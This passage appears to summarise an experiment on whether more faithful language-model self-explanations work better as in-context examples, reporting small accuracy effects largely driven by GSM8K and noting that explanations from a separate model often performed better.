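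Choosing the most faithful explanations instead of random ones raised average accuracy by only about 1 percentage point with either measure. With the three-part measure, the whole gain came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and mostly from one model, whose accuracy rose from 55% to 90%. On the other five datasets, average accuracy fell slightly.

Choosing the least faithful explanations lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points with the three-part measure and by 4.1 points with the editing measure. But the 4.1-point drop was also due to GSM8K. On the other five datasets, the explanations that scored lowest on the editing measure raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points over random ones, more than the 1.1 points gained with those that scored highest.

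The experiment is a weak test of how fidelity affects usefulness, because the explanations did not describe the models' own decisions. The researchers chose questions that each model had answered wrongly and asked it to explain the correct answer. This makes sense for examples meant to prevent mistakes, but the fidelity scores are little help in understanding why the model made its original error.

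Explanations written by a separate language model usually worked better as examples than self-explanations. On a set of common-sense questions, average accuracy was 79.9% with random explanations from GPT-4o-mini and 75.3% with random self-explanations. The examples did not need to describe the model's reasoning, because they were meant to improve its answers. A developer who wants to know why the model failed needs a self-explanation of the wrong answer, and should test it by changing the supposed cause and rerunning the model.
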